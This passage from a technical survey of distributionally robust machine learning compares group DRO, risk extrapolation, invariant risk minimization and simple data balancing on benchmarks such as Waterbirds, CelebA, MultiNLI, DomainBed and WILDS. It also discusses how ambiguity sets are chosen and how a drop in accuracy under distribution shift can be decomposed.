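| A known clinic grows | Yes | Yes, if all clinics use the same standard | Yes | Only if the ball is large | Yes |
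| A new clinic joins | Only if training has the same films | Only if training has the same films and the standard is the same | Only if it matches a mixture of known clinics | If its films are close to training films | If its films are close to a mixture of known clinics |
| The diagnostic standard changes | Partly, if radiologists disagreed in training | No | Only if a clinic with similar films already uses the new standard | Only if labels can change | Usually only if a clinic with similar films already uses the new standard |
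| A scanner adds slight distortion | No | No | No, unless a clinic already has that distortion | Yes | Yes |

The new clinic is the hardest change to classify because it could differ from the others in many ways. If it serves similar patients with the same equipment, its films may differ from the other clinics' only by chance, and almost any method will work. If it treats children and all the others treat adults, a Wasserstein ball has to be very large to include it.

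Combining all the ambiguity sets would cover more changes, but each added distribution can raise the worst-case loss and never lower it. The model may then be less accurate under likely changes because it was also trained to handle unlikely ones.

### Attempts to go beyond mixtures

Krueger and colleagues extend group DRO by letting some of the weights be negative. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), assumes that deployment will differ from training in the same directions in which the training groups differ from one another, but perhaps by more. The weights still sum to 1, but each can be as low as $\lambda_{\min}$, which is below zero. With *m* groups and losses $R_g$, the objective is

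$$\max_{\sum_g\lambda_g=1,\ \lambda_g\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_g\lambda_gR_g(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_gR_g(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_gR_g(\theta)$$

With two clinics and $\lambda_{\min}$ = −1, the adversary gives a weight of 2 to the clinic with the higher loss and −1 to the other. A model with losses of 0.10 and 0.20 then has a worst-case loss of 0.30, while a model with losses of 0.21 and 0.22 has one of 0.23. REx ranks the second model higher, although it is worse at both clinics, because its loss hardly changes from one to the other. Group DRO ranks the first higher. In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more effective to penalize the variance of the group losses.

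They tested REx on coloured digits, where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. A green digit had an 80% chance of being 5–9 in one training environment and a 90% chance in the other. In the test environment the chance was 10%. Mixtures of the training environments cover only the range from 80% to 90%, but weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, so the test environment is an extrapolation of the training ones.

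Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. In their earlier example with one cause and one effect of the outcome, the best coefficient for predicting the outcome from the effect alone is about 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other. The best coefficient on the cause alone is 1 in both. IRM therefore aims to keep the cause and discard the effect. Formally, it chooses a representation Φ and a classifier *w* to solve

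$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_e(\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ in every environment } e$$

This is hard to solve, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It treats *w* as a single number multiplying the model's output, and penalizes the model if changing *w* would lower the loss in any environment.

If IRM finds the causes of the outcome, it protects against any change, however large, that doesn't alter how those causes relate to the outcome. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) notes that sets based on causal interventions can include shifts of any strength and need not be centred on the training distribution.

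On the coloured digits, average-loss training got 17% of the test images right, group DRO 22%, IRM 67%, and REx with the variance penalty 69%. The best possible score was 75%. But some of these results depended on settings tuned on the test environment. Krueger and colleagues also tested the methods in DomainBed, a benchmark suite for this kind of generalization, choosing settings with data from the training environments only. Average-loss training, IRM and REx then all scored about 52% on a version of the coloured digits. On three other image datasets, they were within 1.5 percentage points of one another.

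### Objections to extrapolation

REx's weights may not describe any real distribution. If a kind of film makes up 10% of one clinic's data and never occurs at another, weights of −1 and 2 give it a probability of −10%. A more practical problem is that some groups are harder than others for reasons no model can fix. If one clinic's films are too blurry to read reliably, a model can equalize the losses only by doing worse everywhere else. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that REx did badly on simulated tasks of this kind.

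Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, question whether REx's objective captures extrapolation. Its formula is a fixed combination of the average loss and the largest loss, so the adversary still chooses from a finite list. They study a different game, in which the learner updates its model after each environment and its total loss is compared with that of the best single model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no method can guarantee faster improvement than average-loss training or a noisy version of it, in either interpolation or extrapolation. This result has little bearing on a model that has to work in a new environment before anyone can update it.

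IRM needs data from many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), the same three researchers analyse a model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others vary with the environment. If the data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than dimensions in the varying features. Ten clinics would be enough if the varying features had nine dimensions, but in X-rays they probably have many more.

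They show that when the function isn't linear, a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and behave almost exactly like the right predictor on the training data, yet act like a model trained to minimize average loss in distant environments. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy can be close to zero. They derive similar results for several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the losses.

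The practical version of IRM can also fail on very small problems. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the coloured digits to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training and test. Colour disagrees with it 20% or 25% of the time in training but 90% of the time in the test. The test loss is 0.28 with average-loss training, 0.18 with exact IRM and 0.38 with the practical version. The three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so they differ only in confidence. Still, the practical version is designed to ignore colour, and here it depends on colour more than average-loss training does. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments would not always prevent this.

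### Choosing the set and its radius

A designer with data from ten clinics can choose the radius by training on nine of them with each candidate radius, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every clinic has been held out. This requires records of where each film came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of shuffling the data destroys information about how they vary between sources. Holding out a random tenth of the shuffled films would select the radius that works best when deployment matches training. Even holding out whole clinics tests only the kinds of difference between those ten, so it can't show how much protection the model needs against a standard that none of them uses yet.

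Another approach sets the radius according to the amount of data. The hierarchical set uses $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, for example, because a smaller sample is likely to differ more from its population. This makes sense for sampling error but less so for deployment shift. A hundred times as many photographs of waterfowl would shrink the radius to a tenth of its size, but seabirds would look just as different from waterfowl as before.

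Designers can use domain knowledge to decide which parts of the data are free to change. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong suggest limiting the shift to a few variables, such as location for an image collection that comes mostly from western Europe and the United States. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds its ambiguity set from the changes in inputs and labelling that the designer expects in a particular task, instead of a standard ball. Its algorithm perturbs each training example within those limits and trains the model on the perturbed examples.

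A designer who uses a learned adversary, a second model that finds the hard cases, still has to choose that model. The linear adversary that worked best for Lahoti and colleagues can't pick out a small cluster in the middle of the data. A neural network might find the cluster, but it might also pick out individual mislabelled examples.

Hongseok Namkoong, who helped develop several of these methods, argues that the usual choices of ambiguity set are arbitrary. His talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes them as "primarily driven by mathematical convenience" and proposes that researchers study real shifts first and design sets to match. On data from US states, he found that the worst-case distributions did not resemble the real target states. Training tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states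 but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states. Basing the set on observed shifts didn't fully solve the problem, because the results varied widely depending on which variables he allowed to change.

The choice among standard sets may also matter less than other decisions. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on tabular data with natural shifts. The type of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

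Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three states or the three pairs of states.

| Method | Tested in the training state | Tested in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, average loss | 63.7% | 62.6% |
| XGBoost (a tree-based method) | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| CVaR set | 66.4% | 60.9% |
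| Chi-square set | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| KL set | 65.0% | 61.2% |

All three ambiguity sets did better than the neural network in the training state but worse in another state. The third position would predict this for sets that only reweight the data, although differences of a point or two may be partly chance. Outside the training state, the three sets gave nearly the same results, so switching between them would not have helped.

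These results are a strong argument against treating a convenient ball as a forecast of deployment. They matter less if the set expresses a requirement. A hospital that will not accept poor results for any tenth of its patients has a reason to use CVaR with α = 0.1 even if it expects its mix of patients to stay the same.

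## When deployment only changes the mix of known groups

Group DRO is most likely to help when deployment contains the same groups as training in new proportions, because its ambiguity set then includes the deployment distribution. In experiments with this kind of shift, it often raises worst-group accuracy by a lot. It is less clear that the worst-case objective causes the gain, because Group DRO also uses group labels in training, and researchers usually tune it on validation data with group labels. Those labels could explain much of the improvement.

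### How the algorithm works

The standard algorithm comes from Sagawa and colleagues. It gives each of the *m* groups a weight $q_g$, which starts at 1/*m*, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group *g* at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
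4. Change the model's parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Here $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights react to the losses, and $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a minibatch instead of a single example.

Suppose two groups' losses stay at 0.1 and 1.1 for a while, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. After 100 examples from each group, the harder group's weight is *e* times the easier group's, so the weights are 73% and 27%. After 300 examples from each, they are 95% and 5%. If the model then improves on the harder group until the losses are equal, the weights stop changing. They move back towards equality only if the other group's loss becomes the higher one.

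Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between their own algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where *T* is the number of steps. The bound on this gap is also roughly proportional to the number of groups, so twice as many groups may need four times as many steps. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

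If $\eta_q$ is zero, the weights stay equal, and the algorithm becomes ordinary training on a sample that balances the groups. Only step 3 depends on the worst-case objective.

### Waterbirds, blond men and negation

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets, each with a feature that predicts the label for most training examples but not all.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
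|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds of each type had the matching background. The image experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the text experiments used a pretrained BERT, an early language model.

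With the usual settings and training to convergence, group DRO and average-loss training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of every group's training photographs correctly, so the theorems on reweighting would predict little difference. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. In some runs they made the penalty on large parameters 1,000 or 10,000 times stronger than usual, and in others they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for the image models. The table shows worst-group accuracy for average-loss training and then for group DRO.

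| Dataset | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | (did not help) | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularization widened the gap between group DRO and average-loss training on the image datasets partly by making average-loss training worse. When a network can't fit all the training data, average-loss training fits the common groups at the expense of the rare one. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly even in the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A fair comparison should therefore use the best settings for each method.

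Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With group DRO and the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\text{training loss of group } g+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 but only 0.03 to that of a group of 3,498, so the algorithm keeps prioritizing the small group after the training losses become equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. With *C* = 4 on Waterbirds, it improved performance on the small groups but reduced it too much on the large ones.

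In the main comparison, they searched over penalties and stopping times for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tested the simplest alternative, sampling every group equally often without adjusting the weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
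|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO was 1.4 to 3.5 points less accurate on average than average-loss training, but it would be more accurate overall after a small shift. Suppose deployment has the same mix of cases as training, plus extra cases from the group where average-loss training does worst. Based on the figures in the table, group DRO would be ahead once the extra cases made up about 11% of the total on Waterbirds or MultiNLI, or 5% on CelebA.

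The evidence for the objective itself is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, balanced sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. Group DRO led by 5.6 points on CelebA, but that is a difference of only about ten photographs, since the reported standard errors imply that the worst group in the test set had about 180. It led by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, but only group DRO could use the group-size adjustment, which had added 5.9 points in the separate test.

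On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO led by 12.9 points, far more than chance would explain. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

### Simple balancing with equal tuning

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a wider search over settings, trying 50 random combinations for each method and running each one five times. They selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. They also added CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, where the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

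Subsampling, one of their methods, randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
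| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The first row changed most from the earlier results. Average-loss training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Both teams used the same type of network and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. The most likely reason for the difference is that Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. Much of group DRO's original lead on the image datasets therefore seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

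Group DRO's lead over balanced sampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, both methods average 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model needs other features to do well on most of the data. Subsampling discards most of the examples that would teach those features, and balanced sampling with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO can put just enough weight on the rare groups to correct a mild problem. This is plausible, but the amount of data discarded can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps about 4% of MultiNLI, 5% of Waterbirds and 3% of CelebA, and it works well on the two image datasets. Judging how two sentences are related may take more examples than recognizing a bird.

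Subsampling also ran about seven times as fast as group DRO and depended much less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. This fits the theorems on reweighting, because discarding examples changes the training data itself.

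### Training in two stages

Another group of methods trains a model in the ordinary way and then corrects it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested what an ordinary network learns from Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images, but 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the land or water. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

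Their correction is to discard the last layer and fit a new one, by logistic regression, to a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues reported these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
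| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

If a new last layer on ordinary features does about as well as group DRO, learning good features doesn't require a worst-case objective. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which features from average-loss training were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the new layer learns from validation examples with group labels, while group DRO uses those examples only to choose settings. This matters for Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of waterbirds on land and water in the validation set. That set must therefore contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. When Jo and colleagues fitted the new layer to training examples instead, it was almost level with group DRO on Waterbirds (90.2% against 90.6%) but far behind on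 CelebA (80.7% against 89.3%) and on coloured digits (59.8% against 73.1%). Much of the method's success seems to depend on having fresh examples from the rare groups.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

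Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, needs no group labels for the training data. It trains a model briefly, uses the examples that model gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare groups, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But when Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method in the same way, its mean worst-group accuracy across their four datasets was 74.1%, only 0.6 points above average-loss training. Balancing the classes, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%.

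### A broader benchmark

Yang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, training more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random settings for each method. In the tests with known groups, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, which makes every method look better than it would in practice. The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets. Two are medical. In one, the model predicts whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, and in the other it predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die.

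| Dataset | Average-loss training | Equal group weights | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 72.5% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 68.9% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| Clinical notes (MIMICNotes) | 18.7% | 60.5% | 6.7% | 72.6% |

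Group DRO beat equal weights on MultiNLI again, by 7.2 points. Three teams have now found a clear lead on that dataset, so the lead is probably real. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 8.3 points behind equal weights.

On the clinical notes, a simpler method did just as well as the worst-case objective. Few patients died, so a model can be right 91% of the time while missing most of the deaths. A loss function that corrects for class frequency reached 73.1% without an adversary. Group DRO seems to have helped mainly by correcting the class imbalance.

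Yang and colleagues also ran the methods without group labels, so group DRO had to treat each class as a group. Its worst-group accuracy then averaged 64.5% across the 12 datasets, almost the same as the 64.3% for sampling the classes equally. Average-loss training reached 59.9%, and CVaR training reached 57.8%.

### What the labels and the objective each contribute

Methods that seem comparable often use different information. *ProME* therefore sorts its baselines by whether they use group labels to train the model, to select it, or to fit part of it to the validation data. Idrissi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much each ingredient adds to mean worst-group accuracy:

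| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training, selected by average validation accuracy | 57.9% | |
| Average-loss training, selected by worst-group validation accuracy | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
| Balanced sampling, selected the same way | 78.4% | 4.9 points |
| Group DRO, selected the same way | 80.5% | 2.1 points |

By this estimate, about two thirds of the total gain comes from choosing settings and stopping times with the worst group in mind. Group labels in the training data contribute about a fifth, and the worst-case objective about a tenth.

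The shares depend on the order of the steps. If the designer selects every model by average accuracy, group DRO reaches 65.6% and balanced sampling 61.2%, so the objective adds 4.4 points instead of 2.1. The objective may therefore help more when validation is poor. But subsampling, which discards data, reaches 68.4% under the same conditions, so it would still be the better choice for a designer without group labels for validation.

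Group labels in the validation set may be less necessary than they appear from these figures. Yang and colleagues selected models by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. On average, the selected models' worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points below when selecting by overall accuracy. Worst-class selection probably works because the worst group tends to belong to the worst class. Blond men, for example, are in the smaller of CelebA's two classes. The gap with worst-class selection was larger in some cases, at 5.0 points on CelebA and 6.9 on a set of X-rays from two hospital systems.

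The group labels used in training don't have to be perfect either. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. With a strong penalty, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for average-loss training.

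### Newer tests and large pretrained models

ResNet-50 and BERT are small by current standards. Recent work is more varied, but little of it tests the objective on its own.

A 2025 comparison by Jo and colleagues still uses the standard image benchmarks. On CelebA, group DRO reached 89.3%, while a method that starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data reached 91.0%. On Waterbirds the two were almost level, at 90.6% and 90.3%.

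*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a much larger gap in income prediction after a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with average-loss training, 3% with worst-case training that ignored the groups, and 56% with group DRO. A new method that also allows for uncertainty within the groups reached 61%. Worst-case training needed the group information here, but the experiment didn't include simple balancing, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the worst-case objective rather than the group labels.

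*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that group DRO usually corrected models better than retraining the last layer, though it took more computation. It generally did worse than two other correction methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD. On one artificial dataset, the uncorrected model got nearly all the minority examples wrong. Group DRO corrected about half of those errors but made the model less accurate on the majority.

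Better pretraining can also raise worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues used average-loss training to train a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. The benefit of retraining the last layer on balanced data shrank from 29 points to 5. On a set of chest X-rays, the benefit shrank only from 30 points to 24, perhaps because Instagram has many birds but few X-rays. A large collection doesn't guarantee this improvement, since the same type of network reached only 40.4% on Waterbirds after OpenAI pretrained it on 400 million captioned images.

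For large pretrained models, the choice of groups can strongly affect performance. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapts vision models using metadata that datasets already contain. In a test on microscope images of cells, group DRO scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines, but 42.3% when they were laboratory plates. Dividing the data too finely leaves little data in each group, and differences between plates may have little to do with the task. The convergence bound also gets worse as the number of groups grows.

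*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* measures how much accurate group labels help pretrained tabular models. On five datasets, the paper's robust adaptation method had a mean worst-group accuracy of 73.7% with the true groups and 72.6% with groups estimated from the data. Standard group DRO reached 71.8% with the true groups. The new method therefore gained about one point from accurate labels, which suggests that estimated groups are often good enough for models of this kind.

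A worst-case objective can also be used to choose how to combine several existing models. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tests this under shifts of increasing size. With no shift, the combination chosen using DRO was 77.5% accurate and the one chosen using average loss was 78.5% accurate. Under the largest shift, the figures were 69.9% and 67.1%. DRO therefore provided some protection but was slightly less accurate when there was no shift. Robust satisficing, the approach the paper proposes, provided more protection. It sets an acceptable level of loss and limits how quickly the loss can rise above that level as the shift grows. It was 77.6% accurate with no shift and 72.0% under the largest.

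### An experiment that would isolate the objective

A cleaner test would run Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm with the same pretrained model, training data, group labels and sampling throughout, and vary only how it sets the group weights. It would need four versions:

- **Equal weights:** $\eta_q$ is zero, so the algorithm only balances the groups.
- **Tuned fixed weights:** the designer makes each group's weight depend on its size and uses validation data to decide how strongly.
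- **Group DRO:** the weights respond to the losses during training.
- **Replayed weights:** the designer averages the weights from a group DRO run, fixes them at those values and trains a new model from the beginning.

Group DRO and the tuned fixed weights should get the same number of trials. The group-size adjustment only adds a constant to each group's loss, so it has no effect when the weights are fixed, but tuning the weights also makes up for this. Selecting models by average, worst-class and worst-group validation accuracy in turn would show how much each result depends on labels in the validation set.

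The tasks should include some like MultiNLI, where equal weights have failed, and some like Waterbirds, where they have worked. They also need larger test sets. When accuracy is near 90%, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 900 test examples from the worst group, five times as many as CelebA has. If the researchers report accuracy for every group, anyone can calculate how each model would do on a new mixture of the groups.

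If tuned fixed weights do as well as group DRO, a designer with group labels has little reason to use a worst-case objective. If the tuned weights do worse but the replayed weights match group DRO, the objective is useful for finding good weights. If group DRO beats both, the changes in the weights during training must matter, and fixed weights of this kind can't replace it.

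## When deployment brings conditions absent from training

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually hasn't contributed to the classifier's training data, so it will often be outside the ambiguity set of group DRO. Worst-case training could still help, for instance by stopping a model from relying on the quirks of the largest training hospital, but it has seldom helped in the large comparisons so far.

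### DomainBed and WILDS

The two best-known comparisons date from 2020, and their networks are small by current standards. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests image classifiers on kinds of images they didn't see in training. In one of its seven datasets, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each kind of image in turn and tried each of nine methods with 20 random settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

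When settings were chosen using held-out data from the training conditions, average-loss training was 67.0% accurate on the unseen conditions and group DRO was 65.5% accurate. No method beat average-loss training by more than a point. Three quarters of group DRO's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and average-loss training scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, group DRO was only 0.4 points behind on average. When settings were chosen using data from the test condition, group DRO still trailed by half a point overall.

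Careful tuning mattered here too. Average-loss training with a larger network and more varied image augmentation beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. They note that the same techniques might also improve the competing methods.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses more realistic shifts, in ten datasets assembled with help from specialists in each field. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking results on a validation set from a further group of unfamiliar conditions, such as another set of cameras. The table covers six of the datasets. The scores are accuracies, except for the animal and molecule tasks, which use other measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

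| Task | New in deployment | Average loss, familiar conditions | Average loss, new conditions | Group DRO, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
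| Land use in satellite images (worst region) | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Code completion | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO scored below average-loss training on nine of the ten datasets, although some of the gaps, including the one for tumours, were within the variation between runs. It gained 14 points on the tenth, CivilComments, which is also the one dataset where deployment contains only known groups.

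Results on satellite images suggest one reason for the failures. Koh and colleagues found that the gap between regions appeared only when they tested on later years. An adversary that weights regions by their training losses can't account for this gap, because the gap is absent during training.

### Newer comparisons

Average-loss training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of average-loss training, beat all the recent methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or other signals. The best of eight specialized methods scored 66.6% on judging sentiment, against 65.6% for average-loss training, and 78.2% against 69.9% on diagnosing motor faults. A network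 trained on data from the new operating conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the faults correctly. Group DRO was not one of the eight methods, so these results are evidence about the strength of average-loss training more than about worst-case training.

Recent tables that include group DRO often repeat old results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 84.4% for group DRO and 85.5% for average-loss training on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but it takes both figures from earlier papers. The same two figures appear in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

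*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also objects to how these benchmarks score methods. Averaging over test conditions can hide an improvement in the worst few, so it recommends reporting how performance is distributed across many conditions. This is a fair criticism of DomainBed, but it doesn't explain why group DRO failed to lead on the satellite image and product review datasets in WILDS. WILDS scores the first by accuracy in the worst region and the second by accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

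### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

These benchmarks show that accuracy falls, but not what kind of shift caused the fall. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the effect of new inputs from the effect of a new relation between inputs and outcomes.

The difficulty is that the two relations can only be compared on inputs that occur in both places. If the training data contain no patients over 80, nothing in them shows how such patients used to fare. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution *S*, which gives most weight to inputs that are reasonably common in both the training distribution *P* and the target distribution *Q*:

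$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $L_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input *x* under the training relation and $L_Q(x)$ its expected loss under the target relation. The total change is then the sum of three steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

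Suppose 80% of the training films are clear and 20% are blurry, and the new hospital has the reverse. The classifier is wrong on 2% of clear films and 20% of blurry ones in training, but on 5% and 30% at the new hospital. The shared distribution is half clear and half blurry. The overall error rate is 5.6% in training. It rises to 11% when the mix of films changes to the shared one, to 17.5% when the relation between films and labels also changes, and to 25% when the mix changes to the new hospital's. The conditional shift, which is the change in that relation, accounts for 6.5 of the 19.4 points of added error, or about a third.

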